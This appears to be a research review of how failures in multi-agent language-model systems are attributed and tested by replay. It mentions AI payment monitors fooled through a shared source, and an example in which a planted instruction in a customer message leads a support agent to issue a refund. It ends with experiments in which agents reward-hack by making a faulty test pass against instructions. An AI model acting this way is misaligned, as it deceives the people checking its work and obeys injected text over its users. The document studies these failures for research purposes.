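Claude also judged that restoring the agents' own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the brief or the stopping rule, so a restored team would probably have repeated it. Yet Claude listed saved checkpoints as a useful control in only one run, probably because a checkpoint can't reveal an error, and something else has to detect the error before the team knows to go back.

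### Verifiers with the same blind spots

A verifier can have good instructions and full access to the evidence, and still miss an error because it tends to make the same mistake as the worker. The chance that a wrong result gets through is:

Pr(worker is wrong) × Pr(verifier accepts, given that the worker is wrong)

A verifier can have high overall accuracy and still approve most of the wrong answers it sees. If a worker is wrong 10% of the time, a verifier that approves everything gives the right verdict 90% of the time and catches no errors.

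The value of a second check depends on how well it catches errors the first one missed. If each check misses 20% of errors independently, 4% of errors get past both. If the second check instead misses 80% of the errors that got past the first, 16% get past both.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested how this depends on the similarity between models. The study had 37 open models solve problems and judge solutions on nine benchmarks. Its main measure, verifier gain, is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. If a model answers 60% of questions correctly and 75% of the answers its verifier accepts are correct, the gain is 15 percentage points.

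Checking helped least when models checked their own answers and most when they checked answers from another model family. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, as would be expected if the checker shared blind spots with the model that wrote the answer.

Another reason self-checking helps only a little is that some models already check their work as they solve a problem, so a second pass has less to find. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the answers from the Qwen3 models but in only 1–2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. All the models had at most 72 billion parameters and are well behind the current best.

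Results were more mixed in a review experiment with stronger models. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions found 64 of the errors (42.7%), while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 85 (56.7%).

In the 29 pieces where a direct comparison was possible, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that wasn't significant. The apparent advantage of using a different model may therefore only mean that GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from a third developer, scored no higher than Claude reviewing its own work.

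The scoring may also have favoured GPT-5.4. Software matched the reviewers' findings to Korean descriptions of the planted errors. In the round that produced the main result, 20 of Claude's 30 reviews were in English, so the software may have missed some of Claude's correct findings. The mixed pair still missed 65 errors.

Adding more models doesn't remove the problem if their errors overlap. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges. By the standard formula, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), where *n* is the number of judges and *r* the correlation, those ten are equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The overlap was stronger among the most accurate judges, even when they came from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that accurate models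 and models from the same developer shared more of their errors.

Different models can still disagree about important results. In three of the twelve checks in *Viva La Vida*, Gemini approved a claimed solution to the open problem and GPT rejected it. With Gemini as its only verifier, the system would have announced a solution three times. A Gemini model had also written ten of the twelve attempts, including at least one of the three that Gemini approved. No expert has examined the three proofs, and a second check by Gemini might also have rejected them.

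Two different models will also make the same mistake if they rely on the same faulty source. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Luca Zanolini of AI monitors that approve payments. In that study, every reliable way of fooling the monitors worked through a source they shared. At the same level of safety, counting independent sources instead of votes blocked 0.9% of legitimate payments, while the best voting rule blocked 7.4%. A reader with a complete trace can look for a shared source by comparing the verifier's inputs with the worker's.

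## Naming the responsible agent and step

A developer repairing a failed system often wants to know which agent to change and which of its steps to read first, rather than the full history of the error. Failure attribution means naming that agent and step.

Sometimes a trace makes it clear which agent and step caused the failure. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents that had to count the films that two top-ten rankings had in common. At step 12, a web-browsing agent retrieved a ranking with *Demon Slayer* in tenth place and *Wonder Woman 1984* just below it. At step 16, an assistant agent counted *Wonder Woman 1984* among the top ten and left out *Demon Slayer*. The team answered five instead of six. The retrieved ranking was right and the later steps only passed on the count, so the natural choice is to blame the assistant agent at step 16.

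Most failures are harder because a reader could reasonably blame several steps, and researchers don't agree on a rule for choosing between them.

### Three rules that can name three steps

The definition that most later work uses comes from Who&When (2025), the collection of 184 failed runs. Take a failed run, replace one agent's action at step *t* with a correct action, and let the run continue from there. If the changed run succeeds, step *t* qualifies. The decisive step is the earliest one that qualifies:

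*t*\* = min { *t* : the run failed, but succeeds once step *t* is corrected }

The responsible agent is the one that acted at *t*\*. In the film example, correcting step 16 changes the answer to six, and no earlier step contains an error.

Chen and colleagues ask a different question in TraceElephant, their collection of 220 failures: when did failure become inevitable?

*t*\* = min { *t* : every feasible continuation of steps 1 to *t* fails }

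They add that an error isn't decisive while another agent still has the job of catching it. If a researcher agent invents a fact and the verifier responsible for catching invented facts approves it two steps later, they label the verifier as the responsible agent.

A reader can also look for the earliest deviation, which Wang and colleagues record as the origin, but correcting that step alone might not have prevented the failure.

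An invented run shows how far these rules can diverge. A user asks how many people visited a museum in 2019.

| Step | Agent | What it does | Rule that names this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Asks the researcher for the 2018 figure | Earliest deviation |
| 2 | Researcher | Opens no document, but reports 412,000 visitors "according to the annual report" | Who&When |
| 3 | Verifier | Has the user's question and the annual report, but approves the figure without opening the report | TraceElephant |
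| 4 | Writer | Answers "412,000 visitors in 2018" | None, though the failure becomes visible here |

The wrong year enters at step 1 and remains in the answer, so step 1 is the earliest deviation. But if the researcher would have made up a number for 2019 too, correcting the plan would have changed nothing. A correct step 2 would have saved the run, because the researcher could see the user's question and look up the right year in the report. Under TraceElephant's rule, the run was still recoverable at that point, since the verifier was responsible for catching the mistake and able to do so.

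Only a rerun could show what the researcher would have done with a correct plan. If the researcher invented the number only because the report had no figure for 2018, a correct plan would have led it to the right answer, and the Who&When label would move to step 1. TraceElephant's label depends on the verifier's instructions and inputs, which a complete trace contains. If the verifier received only the researcher's message, it could not have caught either mistake, and the label would move back to the researcher.

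TraceElephant's formula also needs the added condition about whose job it was. Applied literally, it would seldom lead to blaming the verifier, because the writer might still have opened the report at step 4. Some continuation nearly always leads to success until the run is over, so most labels would fall near the end.

A failed run may have no step at which failure became inevitable. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, looked for such a step in failed runs on τ-bench, where a single agent serves simulated airline and retail customers and the final state of a database determines whether it succeeded. They defined the step strictly, as the earliest change to the database after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result. Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) contained one. In the rest, the agent stopped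 while the task was still achievable, and the labels mark only where it stopped. The share ranged from 0% to 87% across other agents and benchmarks, so the 11% figure is weak evidence about any particular system.

*AgentRx* uses another variant, the first failure from which the run did not recover, and reports that the Who&When label isn't always that step. Jarmak advises engineers to name the first upstream failure that the trace can support, and warns that blaming the last visible error "confuses detection with cause". This is sensible advice for someone who can't rerun the system, but in the museum run it still leaves a choice between steps 1 and 2.

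### How good the Who&When labels are

The Who&When failures come from agent teams answering questions that require web research and other tools. Of these runs, 58 are "hand-crafted". They come from Magentic-One, a team of agents designed by people, and typically last about 32 steps. The other 126 are "algorithm-generated". They come from teams that CaptainAgent assembled for each question, and typically last about 10 steps.

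Experts spent about 84 hours labelling the 184 runs, or roughly 27 minutes on each, and marked 15% to 30% of their labels as uncertain. They judged what a correction would have done by reading the traces, rather than by running the experiment the definition describes, and they didn't have the agents' inputs. So when an automated reader disagrees with a label, the label may be wrong.

In 2025, the best automated results were 53.5% accuracy in naming the responsible agent and 14.2% in naming the step, and some methods did worse than random guessing. On the hand-crafted runs, Naagarajan and Streif put the original study's best step accuracy at 8.8%, while always naming the last step, without reading the run, would have been right about 12% of the time. On the algorithm-generated runs, always naming the first step is right about 16% of the time.

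Naming the responsible agent is much easier than naming the step. A team may have only four or five agents, and a method that picks the wrong step can still pick one taken by the right agent.

### Current accuracy

Results have improved a great deal since then. An early advance was *AgenTracer*, a small model that its developers trained on failures produced by altering runs, and which beat much larger general-purpose models. The table shows the 2025 figures next to recent ones:

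| Reader | Runs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best results in 2025 | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| GLM-5.2, whole trace in one prompt | All 184 | 62.5% | 17.9% |
| GLM-5.2 with ErrorProbe, the best earlier method on steps | All 184 | 59.8% | 43.5% |
| GLM-5.2 with DeFA | All 184 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, prompted directly | Algorithm-generated sample | 65.1% | 52.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, prompted directly | Hand-crafted sample | 67.9% | 35.7% |
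| Opus 5, prompted directly | Algorithm-generated sample | 66.7% | 50.8% |
| Opus 5, prompted directly | Hand-crafted sample | 82.1% | 35.7% |

DeFA, the method from Deng and colleagues, uses a language model to first map which steps used which earlier instructions and results. The model then marks every step that may have broken a requirement of the task, and traces where that step got its information and what later steps did with it. Finally, it compares the marked steps using the Who&When criterion, which is whether a correct action was possible at that step and would have turned the failure into a success.

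This helps most with choosing between neighbouring steps. Given the whole trace in one prompt, GLM-5.2 identified the exact step in only 17.9% of runs but came within one step in 46.7%. It came within three steps in 68.5% of runs, compared with 71.7% for DeFA. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the single prompt did slightly better than DeFA at coming within three steps. Three steps either way covers most of a ten-step run, so this measure is a weak test for short runs. A developer who plans to read the surrounding steps anyway may still gain little from DeFA.

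The directly prompted results come from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The paper's percentages are consistent with samples of 63 algorithm-generated and 28 hand-crafted runs. If so, GPT-5.6 Terra found the right step in 43 of 91 runs, or 47%, with only direct prompting. That is close to DeFA's 52.7%, though the two studies used different sets of runs. With only 28 hand-crafted runs, one run changes a model's score by 3.6 points, so the ranking of models on those runs means little. Stronger models have also come out since the study.

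Zheng and colleagues focused mainly on small models, whose internal activations seem to contain more information about a failure than their answers do. They trained simple classifiers to find the labelled step from these activations. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the classifier was right on 47.6% of the algorithm-generated runs, while the best of three prompting methods was right on 14.3%. However, the classifier learned from labelled examples, so it may have picked up some of the annotators' habits as well as the information in the activations.

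### What TraceElephant adds

TraceElephant collects failures from Magentic-One, CaptainAgent and SWE-Agent. Chen and colleagues recorded these failures with the agents' inputs. SWE-Agent is a single programming agent, but the annotators treat its planning and tool use as separate components.

Three experienced developers labelled the failures. Before they discussed their answers, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step. Alpha corrects for chance agreement, as kappa does, and works with any number of readers, so these scores are fairly good for a hard judgement. But agreement can only be measured on traces with at least two readers, and the paper says that the annotators divided the traces evenly among themselves for this round, without saying how many traces had a second reader. The final labels are unanimous because the annotators talked until they agreed.

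The best method that only read the traces named the right step in 30% of failures when it had the agents' inputs and information about the system as a whole, such as role prompts and design documents. Accuracy fell to 23% without the system information, and to 17% without the inputs as well. The paper's headline figure of a 76% improvement is the relative gain from 17% to 30%; the absolute gain is 13 percentage points. Adding both kinds of information also raised accuracy in naming the responsible agent from 54% to 66%.

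These figures mostly describe GPT-4o, an old model, which was also given the correct answer to the task or the test result. Without that information, step accuracy was 26%. So comparing the 30% with DeFA's 52.7% doesn't show that TraceElephant is harder. The comparison within the study is more useful because the reader stayed the same and only the trace changed.

Accuracy also depended on when the decisive step occurred. In the Magentic-One runs, the reader found 8% of the earliest third of decisive steps, 19% of the middle third and 52% of the latest. A bad plan may look reasonable until a search fails twenty steps later, but the evidence of a late mistake is often close to it in the trace.

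### Experts who mark different steps

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that many failures have no single correct attribution. In its example, one reader thinks the team should have searched the web first and blames the agent that started by writing code. Another considers code an acceptable start and looks for the mistake elsewhere. This is a problem for the Who&When definition, which has the reader substitute a correct action but doesn't specify which one when several would work.

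MP-Bench measures the problem using 289 runs of Magentic-One and CaptainAgent. Three experts independently read every run and marked each step they thought had helped cause the failure, giving a reason and a better action. They received no guidance on what a correct run should look like. The work took 346 hours in total.

Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, exactly two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. These shares imply that when at least one of two experts marked a step, both marked it only about 31% of the time. Pairs of experts disagreed on up to about 60% of the cases.

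The experts disagreed a lot, but they were not choosing one decisive step. Two of them could agree on the main error and still differ about four minor ones. Some of the disagreement may also come from the lack of guidance, much as unclear definitions kept agreement low in the first round on MAST. Chen and colleagues, who gave their annotators a rule, report agreement of 0.64 on the step. MP-Bench is therefore good evidence that experts without guidance list different errors, but weaker evidence that they would name different steps under the same rule.

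To test language models in a way that allows for several answers, In and colleagues then ranked the steps in each run by how many experts had marked them. Each model read the run three times, and they ranked its answers by how often it had marked each step. The score, nDCG@5, compares the top five places of the two rankings. Each step in the model's top five earns credit according to how many experts marked it, divided by log₂(*rank* + 1), so a widely agreed error counts for more near the top. Dividing the total by the best possible total gives a score between 0 and 1.

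Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the hand-crafted runs, where a random ranking scored 0.13, and 0.79 on the automatically generated runs, where a random ranking scored 0.31. Combining single readings from several models worked slightly better than combining three readings by one model. The best combinations scored about 0.50 on the hand-crafted runs and 0.82 on the automatically generated ones. Different models disagreed with one another more than repeated readings by the same model did, so adding a second model probably helps more than adding a second reading by the same model.

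In and colleagues conclude that language models had looked bad at attribution because earlier benchmarks accepted only one answer. That restriction probably lowered their scores somewhat. But nDCG gives partial credit for a roughly correct ranking, so a score of 0.44 can't be compared with getting 14% of steps exactly right. Using nDCG to score each expert against the other two would show how close the models come to a human reader.

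### When a single label is enough

The Who&When rule selects the earliest qualifying step, so it can't produce two answers. Readers may disagree about which step that is, but a supporter of single labels can reply that their disagreement comes from missing information and doesn't make the question meaningless.

*Who&When Pro* (2026) supports that reply with 12,326 failures whose cause is known in advance. It takes successful runs, replays each one exactly up to a chosen point and introduces an error there. According to *ReCast* (2026), *Who&When Pro* keeps only the cases where the error turns success into failure. Undoing the error restores a run known to have succeeded, so the altered step meets the definition by construction.

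Automated readers do far better on these runs. In a sample of 300 text runs, GLM-5.2 with a single prompt found the right step in 69.7%, compared with 17.9% on Who&When. DeFA reached 80.3%. Doubtful labels in Who&When may explain part of the difference, but planted errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones. Even with planted errors, the official scoring accepts more than one answer for some runs.

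The harder problem for single labels is that sometimes no step is decisive. Suppose a team has to add two prices, and two agents each get one wrong. Correcting only one price still leaves the total wrong, so neither step is decisive. Wang and colleagues found a second, independent error in 26 of their 95 failures, and these errors could have had this effect. In TRAIL, another collection of annotated traces, 81% of 143 traces have more than one marked error, but that alone doesn't show how many of those errors mattered.

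Some researchers have therefore changed the form of the answer. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) labels a set of contributing steps for each run. It doesn't count a single failed search as a mistake, since rewording a query is a normal part of searching. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) names one step when it assumes a single root cause and ranks candidate steps when there may be several causes.

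A single label works well when one error caused the failure, as with the films. For a failure that arose naturally, a reader should first check whether correcting the chosen step would leave another fatal error in place. If so, a short list of steps is more accurate and more useful to whoever fixes the system.

### Answers that no agent wrote

All these rules assume that an agent is responsible. Wang and colleagues found many Who&When failures where this is doubtful. In the Magentic-One runs, they repeatedly saw the orchestrator stop after it prompted its model to update the team's progress record and the model provider's content filter rejected the request. The harness then printed a "FINAL ANSWER" that no agent had produced.

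They searched the text of all 184 traces for this pattern, so the count doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. The filter stopped the orchestrator in 26 of the 58 hand-crafted runs and in none of the others. In 25 of the 26, the harness supplied the final answer. The Who&When labels attribute 4 of those 25 failures to the orchestrator and the other 21 to another agent, usually the web surfer.

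The 21 labels may still be right. The web surfer may have wasted so many steps that the team was still working when the filter rejected a request, or it may have fetched the text that set off the filter. In either case, a better action by the web surfer might have saved the run. But if the team was on course and the filter rejected a harmless request, no correction to the web surfer would have helped. A reader would need the rejected request to tell these cases apart, and Who&When doesn't store it.

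Wang and colleagues' detailed records suggest that some failures had more than one cause. In 8 runs, they treated a harness fault as a second contribution, independent of an earlier error that also led to the failure. Correcting the agent in such a run without changing the filter might still produce no answer.

The 25 runs make up about one in seven of the collection and 43% of its hand-crafted part, so they can noticeably affect a method's accuracy. Because the labels include only agents, a method that correctly blamed the filter would be marked wrong on all 25, while one that had learned to blame the web surfer would often be marked right. Wang and colleagues recommend that benchmarks flag these runs and that evaluators report results on them separately.

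*Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* is stricter and excludes failures caused only by a search service that always timed out. That is reasonable for a test of attribution methods, since the cause is obvious and no agent was at fault. A developer should keep such runs, because the service still needs repair. Someone reading a trace can catch many of these cases early by looking for the step whose output contains the final answer. If no agent produced that answer, they should check the harness before judging the agents.

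### Where the error began and where the label falls

Two of the rules can be compared directly on 88 runs from the 95-run study, because those runs also have a Who&When label. Claude recorded the origins without using those labels. The origin matched the labelled step in 40 runs, came earlier in 37 and came later in 11. The two were within one step of each other in 66% of the algorithm-generated runs but only 45% of the longer hand-crafted ones.

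When the error originated before the labelled step, the median gap was three steps. Usually, the team's plan or list of known facts already contained a wrong assumption, and the labelled step acted on it. If correcting the plan alone would not have prevented the failure, a gap is expected under the two definitions. If it would have, the plan was the decisive step under Who&When's own rule, and the label is too late. Nobody has rerun these cases to find out.

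The 11 later origins challenge the labels more directly. Wang and colleagues checked them by hand and found that in most, the labelled step was a real mistake, but the agents later repaired it and a different, uncorrected error caused the failure. If this is right, fixing the labelled step would probably not have prevented those failures. But a language model identified the origins, so they could be wrong too.

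The choice matters most for the 37 runs with earlier origins. A developer who has only the Who&When label might rewrite the instructions of the agent that followed a bad plan, while the planner keeps making the same mistake. If the developer has only the origin, they might fix the planner and overlook an agent that accepts whatever it receives. Once someone has read the trace, it takes little extra work to record both steps and any check between them that should have stopped the error.

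## Testing an explanation by rerunning the system

Saying that a step caused a failure implies that the run would probably have gone better if that step had been different. A trace can't show this, because it records only the run that took place. In the phone run, the phone agent left the username rule out of its report and the team never logged in, but the supervisor might have ignored the rule even if it had received it.

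Researchers often define the cause of a failure by what a correction would have changed, but don't rerun the system to test it. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) uses the Who&When definition of the decisive step, which depends on whether correcting that step would have made the run succeed. But its method has a language model estimate the outcome from the trace, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) point out in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*.

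### Replaying a run from a saved step

An analyst who wanted to test the explanation of the phone run would do the following:

1. Restore the state just before the phone agent's report, including every agent's messages, the apps' databases and anything else that later steps depend on.
2. Change one thing, by adding "the username is the phone number" to the report.
3. Let the same agents continue to the end, and repeat this many times, because a model's output varies.
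4. Run the same number of continuations from the same state with the original report.
5. Subtract one success rate from the other.

Suppose the team succeeds in 11 of 20 continuations with the added clause and in 3 of 20 without it. The effect of the clause is 0.55 − 0.15 = 0.40. Its standard error is √(0.55 × 0.45 / 20 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 20), or about 0.14, so an approximate 95% interval runs from 0.13 to 0.67.

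The clause very likely helps, but the share of otherwise failing runs it fixes could be anywhere from one in eight to two in three. Halving the width of that interval would take four times as many continuations. The nine remaining failures also show that the missing rule wasn't the team's only problem.

### Why unchanged reruns are needed

If the system has a 15% chance of success from the original state, a developer who made a useless change and reran it three times would see at least one success about 39% of the time (1 − 0.85³).

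Luan and colleagues measured how much reruns vary on their 536 failed web tasks. They set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero, but only 68% of complete reruns reproduced the original failure, and only 41% of the failures recurred in all three reruns. Three fresh attempts at each task, with or without criticism of the failed answer, repaired at most 6.9% of the failures. Most of the reruns that didn't reproduce the original failure must therefore have failed in some other way, and a developer could mistake the different failure for progress.

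Their own software records every model response and tool result. During a replay, it feeds these back to the system until the chosen step, and stops if the system makes a request that doesn't match the record. This raised the rate at which replays reproduced the original failure to 81%. One targeted change at a suspicious step then repaired 20% of the failures.

### Redoing a step and dividing the credit

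*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) tests a step without needing to know the right action. The software keeps the earlier steps as recorded, has the same model choose again at that step, and lets the run continue. After many repeats, it reports how much the chance of a bad outcome changed, with a confidence interval. It can also force a particular action, replace a tool result, edit the history, or swap the model.

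In Shah's example, a customer's message to a support agent contains a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Redoing the lookup would sometimes prevent the refund, but only because the agent would then also decide again. To avoid blaming the lookup, the software picks the latest step at which choosing again still measurably changes the outcome. Here that step is the decision, because the refund call only carries it out. With few repeats, though, the software could miss a small effect at a later step and pick a step that is too early.

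Redoing a step also won't reveal a mistake that the agent makes every time. If the phone agent always left out the username rule, redoing its report would have no effect, but adding the rule to the report might make the run succeed.

Some failures need two mistakes. Suppose a researcher agent invents a figure and a verifier approves it, and the run would have succeeded if either had done its job. Suppose also that each agent, acting again, would repeat its mistake 30% of the time, independently of the other. The chance of failure then depends on which steps stay as they were:

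| Steps kept as recorded | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Both | 1.00 |
| The researcher's only | 0.30 |
| The verifier's only | 0.30 |
| Neither | 0.09 |

Redoing both steps lowers the chance of failure by 0.91. Redoing either one while keeping the other lowers it by 0.70, so the separate effects add up to 1.40, more than the 0.91 from redoing both.

Shah divides the credit using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages what each step adds over every order in which the steps could be put back. Putting back the researcher's mistake first raises the chance of failure from 0.09 to 0.30, and putting it back second raises it from 0.30 to 1.00. The researcher's share is the average of these two increases, 0.21 and 0.70, which is 0.455. The verifier gets the same share, and the two add up to 0.91.

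These probabilities match those in a simulated three-step run that Shah used to test the software. The third step was irrelevant, and the software estimated shares of 0.44, 0.45 and about 0 for the three steps.

The rule also handles the team that added two wrong prices, where correcting only one price still leaves the total wrong. If each agent would repeat its error 30% of the time, redoing both steps lowers the chance of failure from 1.00 to 0.51, and the rule assigns each step half of that 0.49 reduction.

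Shah validated the software only on simulated runs whose causes were known in advance. These tests show that the estimates are sound when the model of the run is right, but not how well the software finds causes in real agents' runs.

### Scoring a diagnosis by whether it repairs the run

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tests whether a model that reads a failed run can name one step and one replacement action that would make the run succeed. The runs come from single agents working in the simulated back office of an online shop, where they refund late deliveries and carry out product recalls. A program checks the final state of the shop's records to determine whether a run succeeded. The score is the success rate over five continuations with the new action, minus the rate over five with the agent's original action at the same step. The software discards or shortens free text in the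 new action, so the diagnosing model can't simply send the agent advice.

The test set has 62 failures, averaging 66 steps each. Canale and Soulis kept a failure only if the agent failed at least two of three attempts at the task, counting the original run, and succeeded at most once when they continued the run unchanged five times from its first irreversible action.

Grok 4.7, the best of 13 models, raised the success rate by 51 points, with an interval from 40 to 63. The lowest-scoring model raised it by 32 points. No difference between any two models remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, so the ranking is weak evidence that one model is better than another. There were five failures that no model repaired, possibly because some of those runs contained several independent mistakes.

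When the software continued a run from a random step without changing anything, the agent still succeeded in 28% of continuations. If this rate had not been subtracted, a worthless diagnosis would have appeared to repair more than a quarter of the failures.

One 44-step run shows why the unchanged continuations must start from the same step as the changed ones. The agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and failed because its email to the customer was missing or incomplete. The 13 models proposed these repairs:

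| Step | Replacement action | Successes with the change | Successes without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | Send a different email (nine models) | 4 or 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 34 | Look up a particular order (two models) | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 34 | Look up a different order (one model) | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 42 | Refund €12.26 instead of €2.66 (one model) | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The new refund at step 42 made the outcome worse, since the agent would often have recovered from that point on its own. Five continuations is a small sample, so only the largest differences in the table deserve much weight.

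The run also shows that a repair can work without identifying the original cause, because changes at steps 34 and 43 both helped. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. Making the agent read the policy or correcting the payment could each save that run, but a developer who wants to prevent the next failure needs to know that the agent skipped the policy.

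Always naming the last step as the decisive one works less well when diagnoses are scored by replay instead of against labels. Naagarajan and Streif found that this rule agreed with 67% to 96% of the labels in their tests, mostly because the labels mark where an agent gave up. It did little better than chance on failures whose decisive step a replay could confirm. In ReplayRCA, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45 points when it could choose any step and 28 when it had to change the last one.

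Canale and Soulis also had models watch runs in progress, without knowing how they would end, and with one chance to replace an irreversible action. Four models did both this task and the hindsight task on the same 62 failures. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45 points in hindsight and 31 on live runs, while the other three models showed no clear difference. A model that explains failures well in hindsight may therefore be a poor choice for preventing them.

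The method works best on agents that fail consistently. In 210 attempts by a stronger agent, Qwen 3.8 Flash, only three failures passed the repeat-attempt test, and even those runs succeeded 60% to 80% of the time when continued without changes. A single failure by an agent this strong may therefore be mostly bad luck.

### What reruns added in TraceElephant

Chen and colleagues used reruns to check claims about which step caused a failure, rather than to repair runs. A language model first read the trace and proposed up to three candidate steps, with a reason and an expected output for each. The software then replayed the run up to each candidate, edited that step's input to help the agent avoid the mistake, and checked the next three steps for the expected improvement.

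Accuracy in naming the step rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about six more of the 220 failures. Accuracy in naming the agent rose from 65.9% to 66.7%. These gains are small for the extra work, but the test was also limited. Chen and colleagues stopped after three steps because many of the failures came from the system's design, so even a good correction might not have led to success. They describe no unchanged reruns for comparison, so an agent could have improved by chance. They also scored the results against labels people had assigned by reading, so a rerun that exposed a wrong label would have counted as an error.

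### Claims about an agent's history

Some explanations concern everything an agent has seen so far rather than one action. For example, an agent may fail late in a run because its earlier mistakes are still in its input. Finding mistakes and failures in the same runs doesn't confirm this explanation, because long runs contain more of both, and the two would often occur together even if the old mistakes did no harm.

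Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that a claim of this kind needs an executed counterfactual. The analyst freezes the run partway through, changes only the part of the history that the explanation names, and lets the same agent continue. They describe four kinds of change:

| Change to the history | Explanation it can test |
|---|---|
| Repair the earlier errors | Old errors in the input caused the failure |
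| Keep the words but attribute them to another source | The agent treats its own statements differently from other people's |
| Substitute harmless text of the same length | The length of the history caused the failure |
| Insert an error where there was none | An error of this kind is enough to cause trouble |

In one earlier experiment, models were much more likely to correct a false claim when it came from a user or tool than when the same words appeared as their own reasoning. The rate of explicit corrections rose by 23 to 93 percentage points. Someone who read only a trace where the model left the claim uncorrected might have concluded that it didn't know the right answer.

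Editing an agent's history leaves its changes to the workspace in place. If the agent deleted a file, the file is still missing after the deletion is removed from the history. The experiment then measures the effect of what the agent is told, not the full effect of the deletion.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp's proposed standard lets analysts support a claim with either a rerun or an estimation method that researchers have validated on representative cases with executed counterfactuals. That seems reasonable, since analysts could never rerun every trace they read. Pakhomov and Nijkamp haven't yet run the full set of comparisons they propose.

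### How faithfully a saved state can be restored

All of these experiments assume that the restored run starts in the same state the original run had reached. To test this, Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states in a simulated environment where tool calls sometimes failed at random. A fixed script replaced the model, so any difference had to come from the environment.

Five copies restored from each saved state always behaved the same as one another. But they behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when 5% of tool calls failed, and in 20 when 20% failed. The saved state left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers, so every copy started from the same wrong position. When the researchers saved that position too, the copies from all 24 states matched the original run. Comparing the copies only with each other would have missed the problem. Comparing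 final scores would also have missed it, because the script retried failed calls until they worked.

Liu and Lu (2026, *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*) found a related problem in AppWorld, the environment of the phone run. They reran the recorded code from 71 failed runs by a single agent in a fresh copy of the environment. Only 42 runs reproduced the same printed output, database changes and test results. The number rose to 68 when they also reset the random numbers before each interaction.

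Repeated logins accounted for most of the difference. Of the 30 runs with at least two login requests, one matched without the resets and 27 matched with them. The mismatches were mostly in the text that shows when a login token expires. Ignoring printed text brought the total matches to 66 without the resets and 70 with them. Ignoring it may be good enough when the recorded code runs again, but a live agent could read the changed text and act on it.

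A replay that passes every check can still differ in ways that matter later. Liu and Lu took one run that matched under both methods and added the same short program to the end of each version. One version accepted a login token and created a playlist, while the other rejected the token. The checks had not covered which tokens were still valid. This is one deliberately chosen case, so it doesn't show how common such differences are.

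Exact replay may be impossible when an outside company runs the model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with identical random seeds to one hosted model, and none of the four comparable responses matched. A model on a service they controlled reproduced all 34 calls. With a hosted model, an analyst can still run the system many times from the same restored state, with and without the change, and compare success rates. The analyst can separately check whether the restored state is right by comparing the unchanged runs with the original.

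### Cost and outside services

Testing every step of a 66-step run with 20 changed and 20 unchanged continuations per step would take 2,640 continuations. Canale and Soulis used small models as their agents because the strongest ones would have needed 10 to 100 times as much computing power per test. In practice, an analyst has to read the trace first and choose a few steps worth testing.

Outside services are harder to deal with than cost. Nobody can unsend an email to a real customer, and a web page may have changed since the run. Luan and colleagues guarantee their replays only if the analyst can reset, isolate or restore everything outside the system, and Shah excludes real tools with side effects. Recorded results help up to the point where the analyst changes the run. After that, the agent may make a request that it never made in the original run, and the recording won't contain a result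 for it.

### Comparing many runs instead of replaying one

An analyst who can't restore a saved state can still rerun the whole task several times and compare the runs. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that looks for actions from the failed run that keep appearing when the task is repeated. In the paper's example, a poorly described web search recurs in the failed runs, while the successful runs use a better search. The method identified the labelled step in 29% of the Who&When failures. However, its evidence is a correlation, so an earlier misunderstanding could still be the cause of both the poor search and the failure.

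A controlled experiment removes that ambiguity by changing one feature of the system and comparing many runs with and without it. Vaid (2026) did this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, which covers 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round. The agents wrote programs for problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer. They were instructed not to write code for particular test inputs and to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

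In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, marked "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests. Cheating was much more common in teams than among agents working alone, even in the first round, when the record was still empty. Someone reading those traces might have blamed teamwork. But the team instructions also included a sentence saying that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted, so Vaid tested the sentence separately:

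| | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent working alone** | 4 of 60 cheated (7%) | 30 of 68 cheated (44%) |
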